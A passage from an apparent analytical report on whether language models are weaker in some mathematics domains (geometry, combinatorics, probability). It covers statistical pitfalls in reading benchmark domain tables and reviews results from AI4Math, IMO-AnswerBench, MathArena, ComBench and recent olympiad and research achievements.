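They made this choice with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit but adds a penalty for every extra number in the description. Giving each of the eight models its own profile across the seven domains takes 42 extra numbers. If the analysis used all 10,080 answers, the penalty for these is about 387 points. The simpler description scored better by 163 points, so separate profiles must have improved the fit by about 224 points. If all the models shared one profile, an improvement above 58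 points would occur about one time in twenty. The models therefore probably have different profiles, although the simpler description may still be a good summary.

The strongest models did fairly well even in their weakest domains. Over all settings and runs, Grok-4's lowest domain score was 63.3% and o3-mini's was 60.6%. The other six models averaged 62% or less across domains. So "hard for all models" is fair only if it means that most models scored lower in these domains than in others.

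### Why these domains might be hard

The team's follow-up work suggests some reasons. Grok-4 and o3-mini both failed thirteen problems in every setting, and about half of these involved calculating areas. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues suspect a weakness in finding areas or in working with little information. But an incorrect reference answer would produce the same pattern. One published sample problem, about the area of two squares in a semicircle, appears to have the wrong reference answer (40 instead of 25). On eight other problems requiring spatial visualisation, o3-mini did better than Grok-4, so this ability also seems to vary between strong models.

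The paper mentions one combinatorics problem that only Grok-4 ever solved. The solution depended on setting up a partition function, a formula for counting the ways to split something into parts. One problem is too little evidence to explain results across a whole domain.

Lopez Orozco, Cruz Soto and Peñaloza Pérez, three members of the team, looked at the written solutions instead of the final answers. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, grade 105 solutions by six models on five criteria, including reasoning and clarity. They used a statistical method that places categories close together on a map if they tend to occur together. Geometry and calculus were on the same side of the map as the poor solutions, and logic, combinatorics and algebra were on the same side as the good ones. They suggest that geometry requires a model to visualise shapes, while logic, combinatorics and algebra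 depend more on applying rules to symbols.

Probability stood out mainly on the map's second axis, and Lopez Orozco and colleagues suggest that it may require a different kind of reasoning. Later in the article, they contradict their earlier account of several domains, saying that geometry and calculus suit the models while combinatorics and logic challenge them. Their published coordinates support the earlier account. This evidence is weak because there were about 15 solutions per domain and a language model was the only judge, but it doesn't support the idea that combinatorics is a special weakness.

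### What remains of the claim

The claim is best supported for geometry, which has the lowest average in English, in Spanish once the labels are corrected, and in the rerun. Probability is among the lowest three each time. Combinatorics was low in the first study but close to the middle in the rerun, where changing a few problems could easily have put it above calculus.

All of these results come from the same 105 problems. Repeated runs measure more precisely how the models do on the 15 geometry problems that a handful of students wrote, but another 15 might be considerably easier. The team described AI4Math as a pilot and didn't intend it to support general claims about which models are better. One small set of problems also can't support the further inference that scale and standard prompting have reached a ceiling in these domains.

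## When is a gap between domains evidence of a weakness?

A gap between two domain scores is evidence of a weakness if chance, harder items and mistakes in the benchmark are all unlikely to have produced it. Chance is hard to rule out when a domain has only 15 or 20 items. Having more items mostly solves that problem, but one domain's items may still be harder than another's, and wrong reference answers can make a domain look hard for every model.

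### The interval around one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. The goal is to estimate the model's accuracy on that whole population, called its true accuracy here. A score on a small sample can be well above or below the true accuracy.

If a model's true accuracy in a domain is p and the domain has n unrelated items, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly the typical distance between the score and p. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p, so a 95% confidence interval can include every value of p that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard deviations of it.

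DeepSeek-R1 solved 7 of AI4Math's 15 geometry problems in English, or 47%. If its true accuracy were 25%, the standard deviation of its score would be 11.2 points, and 47% would be about two standard deviations above the expected score. If its true accuracy were 70%, the standard deviation would be 11.8 points, and 47% would be about two standard deviations below. Both are near the edge of the normal range, so the interval for its true accuracy runs from about 25% to about 70%.

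Solving for the two ends gives the Wilson interval, where s is the observed score and z is 1.96:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A simpler and more common formula is s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n). For 7 out of 15 it gives a similar range, 21% to 72%, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. AI4Math lists three models with 15 out of 15 in English number theory. The simple formula gives these scores a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

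In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such formulas on 80,000 simulated test results with known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They also warn that a large benchmark doesn't make the score for a small category more precise. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard original problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories at the time, and some categories had fewer than three.

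All these formulas assume that the items are unrelated. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small Qwen model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each grade-school problem template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. By the textbook formula for related items, the second set provides only about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. A domain with 100 related items may therefore provide much less information than its size suggests.

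### How many items a comparison needs

Comparing two domains takes more items than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. The power of a comparison is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each domain needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For true accuracies of 60% and 75%, this is 7.85 × 0.4275/0.0225, or about 150 items per domain.

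AI4Math has 15 items per domain, about a tenth of that number. With so few items, a test would detect this 15-point difference only about one time in seven. The true difference would have to be about 45 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The MATH test set is large enough to distinguish a big gap between subjects from chance, since its smallest subject has 474 items. For example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's error counts imply accuracy intervals of about 70% to 78% in geometry and 95% to 97% in algebra. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but the geometry items may be harder to solve or to read.

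Comparing two models in the same domain takes fewer problems than comparing two domains. Both models answer the same problems, so an unusually hard problem tends to lower both scores and has less effect on the difference. In Miller's example, taking this into account reduces the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a third. Geometry and algebra scores come from different problems, so a comparison between them doesn't get this reduction.

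### Why rerunning a model is not enough

A domain score depends on which items the benchmark's builders chose and how the model happened to answer them on that attempt. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation between attempts.

Miller considers a case where a model's chance of solving an item is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With one attempt per item, the choice of items contributes one third of the variance and variation in the model's answers to the same item contributes two thirds. Two attempts per item reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Rerunning 15 items indefinitely would therefore be about as precise as running 45 items once, and much less precise than running 150 items once.

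The benefit is smaller for a model that usually gives the same answer, such as Grok-4, whose results changed between runs on only about 10% of the AI4Math problems.

Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its more likely answer. It therefore always passes a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fails one that it used to get right 40% of the time. The answers to each question no longer vary, but the differences between questions grow. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples, which cancels the entire gain.

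### Comparing many pairs of domains

Seven domains form 21 pairs. If a model were equally good in every domain, a test for a difference between any two at the 5% level would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66%. The actual chance is somewhat different because the pairs share domains, but it is still far above 5%.

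Picking out the lowest score in a table causes the same problem. If a model's true accuracy were 60% in each of seven domains, and each domain had 15 items, its lowest domain score would average about 43% and its highest about 77%. The table would show an average gap of about 34 points even though the model has no weak domain.

Holm's method corrects for this. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 21, the next by 20, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Only the pairs before that point count as significant. Peñaloza Perez and colleagues applied it to the three models whose English scores differed significantly across domains when the models received only the problem.

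| Model | Significant pairs before correction | Significant pairs after correction | Surviving gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 21 | 1 | Algebra 79%, geometry 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 21 | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 21 | 2 | Number theory 100%, geometry 33%; number theory 100%, combinatorics 40% |

For DeepSeek-R1, even the 53-point gap between number theory and geometry fails the corrected test, with an adjusted p-value of 0.081. With so few items, only a huge difference could pass, so this result doesn't mean the model is equally good at both. Of the three gaps that do pass, two involve geometry, one involves combinatorics and none involves probability, so the pairwise tests give no direct support for a weakness in probability.

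Correction can also matter on large tests. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for the 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and matching the models' answers question by question might have made some of these gaps significant.

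### Harder items

Even a precisely measured gap can arise because one domain's problems are harder. For the small Qwen model, Qiu calculated that difficulty level accounted for about 26% of the variation in scores between MATH-500 problems, while subject accounted for about 18% among problems of the same level.

Giving every domain the same mix of difficulty levels can reduce this problem. *Token-by-Token Regeneration and Domain Biases* (Evstafev, 2025) uses 27 problems from each combination of MATH's seven subjects and five levels, so a subject can't score low merely because it has more level 5 problems. The set has 945 problems, with 135 per subject, which is close to the 150 needed to detect a 15-point difference.

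Evstafev had ten fairly small models write Python programs that print the answer, with up to ten attempts per problem. Overall, the models did best on algebra and worst on number theory. But number theory was one of the better domains in AI4Math's English results, so its rank depends on the problems, the models and how the models answer. Letting models run programs probably changes the difficulty of some subjects more than others.

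Problems at the same level in MATH can still differ in difficulty, because the levels are relative to the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues note that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a level 3 prealgebra problem is probably easier than a level 3 precalculus problem. Evstafev's design balances the levels but can't remove such differences between subjects.

### Human solve rates

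The success rates of human contestants measure difficulty across subjects. Suppose half of contestants solve each of two sets of problems, one in algebra and one in geometry. If a model solves 90% of the algebra set but 50% of the geometry set, it is weaker in geometry relative to those contestants. This comparison is more informative than the raw scores if the same people attempted both sets.

Problems that people find equally hard may differ in difficulty for models. *M3Kang* (2026), a benchmark built from the Kangaroo school competition, compared models with over 68,000 contestants aged 10 to 18 on 114 problems. It found no significant correlation between the models' performance and the contestants'. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings from the problem-solving website AoPS with the accuracy of language models. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy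 always fell as rated difficulty rose. Problems that were harder for people tended to be harder for models, but there were many exceptions.

*Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025), a study of problems in the style of an American university competition, suggests that models may do well on problems that need long calculations or recalled facts, which people might rate as harder. If one domain contains more of these problems, a model may look strong there without having any particular skill in that area of mathematics, even if the problems in each domain are matched on human solve rates.

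Matching domains on the average accuracy of other models would be circular, because choosing algebra and geometry items with equal average scores would remove the average gap between the domains by design. The test could still show that one model is unusually weak in geometry compared with the others, but not whether geometry is hard for models in general.

A problem's difficulty can also depend on its language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) compared items in English with the same items in other languages, after adjusting for overall differences between the languages. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 32% of those in MMLU were significantly harder or easier than in English. Solve rates from contestants who read a problem in one language may therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model that reads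 a translation.

### Items chosen because a model failed them

Benchmark builders often test problems on a model and keep those it fails. This makes the benchmark harder, but it can also create a gap in scores between two domains in which the model is equally good.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in both algebra and geometry. It has a 70% chance of solving each algebra problem, but in geometry it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. A benchmark's builders run the model once and keep only the problems it fails. When they test it again, it scores 70% on the remaining algebra problems, because its earlier failures there were bad luck, and 0% on the remaining geometry problems, because it can never solve them. The selection creates a 70-point gap between two domains in which the model is equally accurate.

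AI4Math's screening against GPT-4o was milder, because problems that the model solved could stay in the set. The screening may still have distorted GPT-4o's domain scores, so the model's one significant gap, between algebra and geometry, is hard to interpret.

Models that were not used to select the problems should be affected less, though they may share some of GPT-4o's weaknesses. In English geometry, GPT-4o solved 1 problem out of 15 and o3-mini solved 12. This gap could arise because the students selected problems against GPT-4o, or because o3-mini is much better at geometry. Screening with several models, or scoring only problems that the builders wrote before any screening, would make such results easier to interpret.

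### Domain labels

A domain score also depends on which problems the builders file under that domain, and many problems could fit several. One of AI4Math's sample algebra problems asks how many finite words over the letters a, b, c, d and e contain exactly two a's. Words can be any length, so the answer is infinitely many. This counting question could just as well be filed under combinatorics. The sample probability problem, about three dice that can't total 2, requires no calculation of probabilities. Neither problem tests much of what people usually mean by algebra or probability.

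In a domain of 15 items, moving one item to another domain can change the score by almost seven points. Random labelling mistakes usually make gaps smaller. If a fifth of the items in each of two equally large domains really belong to the other, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. Systematic mistakes can make a gap larger or create a false one, for instance if labellers tend to file easy counting problems under algebra and hard ones under combinatorics. Having two people label every item independently and publishing how often they agree would show how serious this problem is.

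AI4Math's English results have the same mismatched item counts as the Spanish ones, with 16 problems under probability and 14 under algebra, so the counts alone can't show that only the Spanish labels are misplaced. McNemar's test and the rerun are stronger evidence for that.

If the English labels are right and only the counts are wrong, geometry, combinatorics and probability are still the three lowest domains. But DeepSeek-V3 would then have solved 15 of 16 number theory problems instead of 15 of 15, and 6 of 14 combinatorics problems instead of 6 of 15. Repeating the team's test with these numbers raises the adjusted p-value for the gap between these two domains from 0.029 to about 0.17, which would leave no significant result for combinatorics in these tests. The two gaps that involve geometry would still be significant.

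### Wrong reference answers

When a reference answer is wrong, a correct response usually gets no credit. Every strong model then fails the item, and the results look the same as they would for a problem that is hard for all models.

Two of AI4Math's four published sample problems have this defect. In the English version of the geometry sample, two squares lie in a semicircle of diameter 10, each with one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the arc. Each diagonal is a radius of length 5, so each square has an area of 12.5 and the total area should be 25, not 40.

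The calculus sample asks for the weight of the largest cylinder that can be cut from a solid sphere of weight p. The reference answer is 3p/(4√2), or about 0.53p, which is the weight of a cylinder as tall as it is wide. A slightly flatter cylinder is heavier, at p/√3, or about 0.58p. Four samples are too few to estimate the error rate in the whole set, but with one wrong reference answer in a 15-item domain, a model that solves every problem correctly would score only 93%.

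Expert-written benchmarks can have many errors too. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a revised version on 12 June, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. According to the *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, the revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate was similar in the hardest tier (19 problems, or 38%) and in the three easier tiers (128 problems, or 43%).

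Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. All the scores rose after the revision, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, as one would expect if the errors had made every strong model lose points on the same problems. An error can also be in the problem statement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* changelog mentions a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

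Gaps between domains can be inaccurate even when the ranking of models is stable. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the problems in both algebra and geometry, but 10% of the reference answers in algebra and 40% of those in geometry are wrong. If every wrong reference answer loses the model a point it would have earned, it scores 81% in algebra and 54% in geometry. Other models lose points in the same way, so the ranking may hardly change, but geometry looks much harder than it is. Correcting the reference answers can therefore matter more for comparing domains than for ranking models.

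### A checklist for reading a domain table

- How many items does each domain have, and how many of them are variants of the same problem? Comparing 60% with 75% takes about 150 unrelated items per domain.
- Do the scores have Wilson or Bayesian intervals, based on the number of items and not on the number of repeated answers?
- How many pairs of domains did the testers compare, and does the gap survive a correction for all of them?
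- What shows that the domains are equally difficult, other than the scores of the models themselves?
- Did the builders use a model to select the items, and is that model in the table?
- Who assigned the domain labels, and do the item counts agree throughout the publication?
- Has anyone checked the reference answers to the items that every model failed?

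## Are language models weak at combinatorics?

On one 2025 olympiad benchmark, combinatorics was the weakest domain for nearly every language model tested, even compared with number theory problems of similar rated difficulty. On another 2025 benchmark, the strongest models did worse in geometry. In 2026, AI systems solved a hard olympiad combinatorics problem and several open research problems. Any remaining weakness in the best systems is therefore probably smaller, but no published table reports its size.

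### IMO-AnswerBench

The clearest evidence of a weakness comes from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 short-answer olympiad problems, 100 in each of four domains, published in November 2025 as part of *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Its builders reworded problems, changed numbers or added irrelevant details to make memorised answers less useful. The table gives percentage scores for six of the thirteen models tested. The last model in the table is the version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

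| Model | Algebra | Combinatorics | Geometry | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.9 | 46.4 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 48.0 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Grok 4 | 75.5 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.0 | 78.0 |

Twelve of the thirteen models scored lowest in combinatorics. The exception, Claude Opus 4, did slightly worse in algebra. GPT-5 scored 28 points lower in combinatorics than in geometry, and Gemini Deep Think 19 points lower.

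These comparisons with geometry exaggerate the weakness, because the geometry problems are easier. The builders rated 46 of the combinatorics problems as hard as the third or sixth problem of an IMO, usually the hardest, but only 11 of the geometry problems. The short-answer format also favoured geometry problems about calculating angles and lengths.

Number theory is a fairer comparison. It has 47 problems at the hardest level, and its problem counts at the other three levels are within two of those for combinatorics. GPT-5 still scored 25 points higher in number theory, and the average gap across all thirteen models was 22 points. With 100 problems per domain, the margin of error on GPT-5's gap is about 13 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini Deep Think's gap was only 9 points, measured in a single run, and could easily be due to chance.

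### MathArena

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on new competitions, in most cases before the problems could have entered the models' training data. They sorted 130 final-answer problems from four 2025 contests into the same four domains, with some problems in more than one. The table shows the results in percent.

| Domain | Problems | Average of 46 models | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
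|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 31 | 64.5 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 48.8 | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| Geometry | 41 | 55.5 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| Number theory | 21 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 88.1 |

Combinatorics has the lowest average, mainly because weaker models did so badly at it. The top ten models all scored lower in geometry than in combinatorics. For GPT-5 the difference was 10 points, which is within the margin of error for groups of about 40 problems.

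The two benchmarks therefore differ on whether combinatorics or geometry is harder for strong models, probably in part because IMO-AnswerBench has easier geometry problems. Labelling may also matter, since Balunovic and colleagues counted non-standard and word-based problems as combinatorics. If some of those were easy for strong models, they would raise the combinatorics score.

### Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO

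The best-known combinatorics failure is on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. Gemini Deep Think solved the other five problems completely but missed this one. Balunovic and colleagues gave the same contest to six publicly available models and had each model choose the best of its 32 attempts at every problem. All six models scored zero on Problem 6, though they also scored almost nothing on Problem 2, which is geometry.

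In Problem 6, Matilda places non-overlapping rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid of unit squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

An obvious layout leaves the diagonal uncovered. In an n × n grid, n − 1 squares lie directly above the diagonal and n − 1 directly below it. Any rectangle that contains two of these squares also contains a diagonal square, so each needs its own tile. This layout takes 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the full grid.

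Small cases make this answer look right. For grids with sides of 1, 2 and 3, the minimum is 0, 2 and 4 tiles. The pattern first fails at side 4, where the diagonal layout takes 6 tiles but the following layout takes 5. Each letter marks one tile, and the dots are uncovered squares.

```
a . b b
a c c .
. c c d
e e . d
```

A larger version of this pinwheel solves the problem, because 2025 is 45². In the first 45 rows, the uncovered squares are in columns 45, 90, 135 and so on up to 2025. In the next 45 rows, they are in columns 44, 89, 134 and so on up to 2024, and each later block of 45 rows shifts them one more column to the left. The tiling places 44² = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 × 45, between the uncovered squares. Another 4 × 44 = 176 tiles fill the edges, for a total of 2,112.

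This construction is hard to find by trial and error. The number of ways to choose the uncovered squares has more than 5,800 digits, and extrapolating from the smallest grids gives the wrong formula. Even on a 4×4 grid, the better layout saves only one tile.

A full solution must also prove that no layout uses fewer tiles. The reference proof in *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. Reading the uncovered squares from the top row to the bottom gives a list of column numbers. The longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting numbers from this list has length a, and the longest decreasing one has length b. By the theorem, ab is at least n, so a + b is at least 2√n, which is 90 here. Any layout needs at least n + a + b − 3 tiles, so the minimum is 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112. The diagonal layout is wasteful because a is 2025 and b is 1, while in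 the best layout both are 45.

### ComBench

Zhang and colleagues built ComBench to find out which parts of olympiad combinatorics are hard for language models. It has 100 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2025. For half of them, the model only has to write a proof. For the other half, it must also produce an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, in a format that a program can check.

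One of these construction problems, based on a 2020 IMO problem, has 1,089 cable-car stations on a mountain, all at different heights. Two companies each run 1,056 cable cars between pairs of stations. Within a company, no two cars share a starting point or a finishing point, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. The task is to plan both networks so that no two stations are linked by both companies, directly or through other stations. One solution arranges the stations, in order of height, in 33 rows of 33. The first company connects neighbours within each row, and the second connects neighbours within each column. No two stations share both a row and a column, so no pair is linked by both companies.

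Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, using a marking scheme written for that problem. For construction problems, a separate program checked the constructed object. If the object failed, a high proof score went down and a low one stayed the same. A proof that just asserts that a suitable object exists therefore can't get full marks.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, with four attempts per problem. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 65.4%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.3% and Kimi K2.6 at 53.5%. Counting only the best of the four attempts raised GPT-5.5's score to 75.3%. None of the models solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO.

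Proof and construction seem to be partly separate skills. Kimi scored 19 points below GPT-5.5 on the problems that required only a proof, but both produced valid objects in 75% of their attempts at the construction problems. Kimi had the highest best-of-four score on the construction half, 83.7%.

The table gives average scores by type of problem. GPT-5.5 was the best model in every category except graph theory, where Gemini 3.1 Pro led.

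| Category | Proof only | Proof and construction | Ten-model average, % | Best model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and construction | 17 | 7 | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Games and processes | 16 | 7 | 31.6 | 65.5 |
| Finding a maximum or minimum | 7 | 28 | 34.1 | 69.5 |
| Counting | 4 | 3 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| Graph theory | 6 | 5 | 59.6 | 75.3 |

The four strongest models each did worst on existence and construction problems, which are about whether an object with certain properties exists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to choose the right object, satisfy all its conditions at once and turn an argument for its existence into a complete example.

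The last part of this explanation has limited support. Seventeen of the 24 problems in the category required only a proof, so the low score mostly reflects difficulty in finding or proving the central claim. Nine of the ten models averaged higher on the construction half of the benchmark than on the proof-only half, though the prompts may have helped with the constructions. In the cable-car problem, the original question is how many cars are needed to guarantee a pair of stations linked by both companies, and the answer is 1,057. The construction task in the same prompt specifies 1,056 cars, which nearly reveals that answer.

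ComBench also can't show that combinatorics is harder than other domains, because it has no problems from them.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 IMO

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first AI system to get full marks at the IMO, scoring 42 out of 42 (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before.

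RedNote said that it had submitted the solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and that no human had intervened. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Huawei's Celia system also got a perfect score, as did 7 of the 666 human contestants. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points.

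These results are relevant to combinatorics only if the contest included combinatorics problems. The areas below are inferred from the problems and solutions in Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026).

| Problem | Subject matter | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replacing pairs of numbers, using their greatest common divisor | Number theory |
| 2 | Proving that a point is equally far from two midpoints | Geometry |
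| 3 | Two players cutting up and sharing a stick | Combinatorics |
| 4 | A game of cutting triangles to reach a given angle | Combinatorics and geometry |
| 5 | Finding all functions that satisfy two inequalities | Algebra |
| 6 | A sequence defined by common factors | Number theory |

Problem 3 is a real test of combinatorics, and it held one of the two positions usually reserved for the hardest problems. Liu Bang marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang Yu marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. The task is to find how much of the stick Liu can guarantee himself.

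Liu does best by dividing the stick into pieces in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ, which guarantees him 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick. As in the tiling problem, a solver has to find a construction and prove that no other does better. But here the small cases are a good guide to the general answer. With one mark each, Liu's best ratio is 1 : 2, which guarantees him two thirds of the stick. With two marks each, it is 1 : 2 : 4, which guarantees him four sevenths.

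The perfect scores therefore show that the best systems can solve a hard combinatorics problem under contest conditions, but not that they would find an unexpected construction like the one for the 2025 tiling problem. One or two problems are also far too few to estimate a domain score.

### OpenAI's result on Ramsey numbers

Research provides stronger evidence that AI can find unexpected constructions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents solutions to, or major advances on, ten long-standing problems. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments and wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the Lean files leave no step unproven.

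One of the ten is about multicolour Ramsey numbers. Every pair in a set of points is joined by a line, and each line is given one of k colours. The k-colour Ramsey number for triangles is the smallest number of points for which every such colouring contains a triangle with three sides of the same colour. For two colours it is 6. With five points, colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue avoids such a triangle, but with six points every colouring contains one.

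Paul Erdős asked how fast this number grows as k increases. UC San Diego's *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles* lists a $250 prize for finding the limit of the number's k-th root and $100 for deciding whether that limit is finite. If the number grew like 4ᵏ, the limit would be 4. An older bound on the same page shows only that the limit is at least about 3.17.

OpenAI proved that the Ramsey number is at least (c·k^(1/3)/log k)ᵏ for some positive constant c. The expression in brackets grows without bound as k increases, so the limit Erdős asked about is infinite. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called Erdős's question a major open problem that he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

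The proof constructs colourings of very large sets of points with no single-coloured triangle. It starts with one point and builds larger colourings in stages, a method Steiner (2026) explains in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*.

1. Take many copies of the previous colouring, called blocks. Give each block its own list of forbidden colours, and recolour the lines inside the block so that they avoid those colours.
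2. For each colour, give every point a label, so that a line of that colour always joins two points with different labels.
3. Colour each line between two blocks with a colour that is forbidden in exactly one of them. Choose it so that if two points in one block connect to the same outside point in a colour allowed in their own block, they have the same label for that colour.

These rules exclude every single-coloured triangle. If the corners were in three different blocks, the triangle's colour would have to be forbidden in exactly one block of each pair, which is impossible with three blocks. If only two corners were in the same block, the third rule would give them the same label, but the second rule would give them different ones. If all three were in one block, the triangle would already have existed in the previous colouring.

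The third step needs a way to choose colours that always works. OpenAI's proof uses one from earlier research on hat-guessing puzzles, in which players guess their own hat's colour from the hats they can see. ChatGPT later extended the construction from triangles to all longer cycles of odd length, and Steiner credits the model with the whole proof.

### Other research results

AI has also produced results in other parts of combinatorics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the 80-year-old unit distance problem, which lies on the border between combinatorics and geometry. The Scientific American article *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in a top journal if humans had produced it alone. *On the ratio of R(k, ℓ) and R(k, ℓ+1)* presents an OpenAI model's proof of a general statement about two-colour Ramsey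 numbers, so AI's successes in combinatorics are not limited to constructions.

Language models have also helped improve bounds on individual Ramsey numbers. R(8, 10) is the smallest number of points for which every red-and-blue colouring of the lines between them contains either 8 points joined only by red lines or 10 joined only by blue ones. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) gives a new lower bound of 345. A human researcher guided OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote and ran a search program. The search found a colouring of 343 points less than two hours after the researcher first asked the agent to improve a bound. GPT-6 Pro found three more from a one-sentence request.

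As Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had tried without success. These results show what the best systems can do in combinatorics, but not how often they succeed or whether they would do better in another domain.

### Possible causes of the gap

The best-supported explanation for the low scores of 2025 is that many combinatorics problems have no standard method. Balunovic and colleagues found that models do better when a problem calls for familiar techniques or symbolic manipulation. In geometry, a model that doesn't find an elegant argument can often assign coordinates and calculate, but many combinatorics problems have no similar fallback.

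The ComBench results fit this explanation. Counting and graph theory, which have more standard techniques, were the easiest categories. Zhang and colleagues classified the 2,945 attempts that didn't get full marks for the proof. In 41.2% of them, the model's main fault was missing the central idea, and in another 20.0% it was working towards the wrong result. But without a similar analysis for algebra or geometry, it isn't clear that models miss the central idea more often in combinatorics.

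A wide range of topics can't explain the gap alone. In IMO-AnswerBench, number theory also covers many topics, yet models scored far higher there.

Long case analysis seems to matter less. It was the main fault in only 3.9% of the ComBench failures. This figure may be too low, because a model that never finds the central idea may not reach the cases, but it is far below 41.2%.

The evidence on searching for constructions is mixed. The 2025 tiling problem shows that every model can fail when the construction is hard to find, but models did relatively well on the construction half of ComBench, and OpenAI's Ramsey colourings are also constructions. Searching may be much easier when a model can write a program and test millions of candidates, as in the work on R(8, 10). Human contestants at an olympiad can't do this, and many benchmarks don't let models do it either.

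A shortage of combinatorics problems in training is a plausible explanation, but it is largely untested. In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) balanced the training problems for MiniMax's M3 model across algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Even with a large search over possible proofs, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, the same as the gold-level systems of 2025. This suggests that balanced data wasn't enough for a perfect score, but they didn't publish a comparison with a version of M3 trained on unbalanced data. Training two otherwise identical models with different shares of combinatorics problems would test the explanation directly.

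## Are language models weak at geometry?

Strong language models do well on geometry problems that ask for a length or an angle, but worse on olympiad geometry that is graded on the whole solution. This difference probably explains much of why geometry is one of the best domains on one benchmark and one of the worst on another. Trouble reading diagrams may lower some models' scores, but it doesn't appear to be the main cause.

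### Two benchmarks with opposite results

On IMO-AnswerBench, the short-answer benchmark from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 11 of the 13 models, including GPT-5, scored higher in geometry than in algebra. The benchmark's builders rated the two sets almost equally hard, with 11 problems in each at the top difficulty level and 32 at the next.

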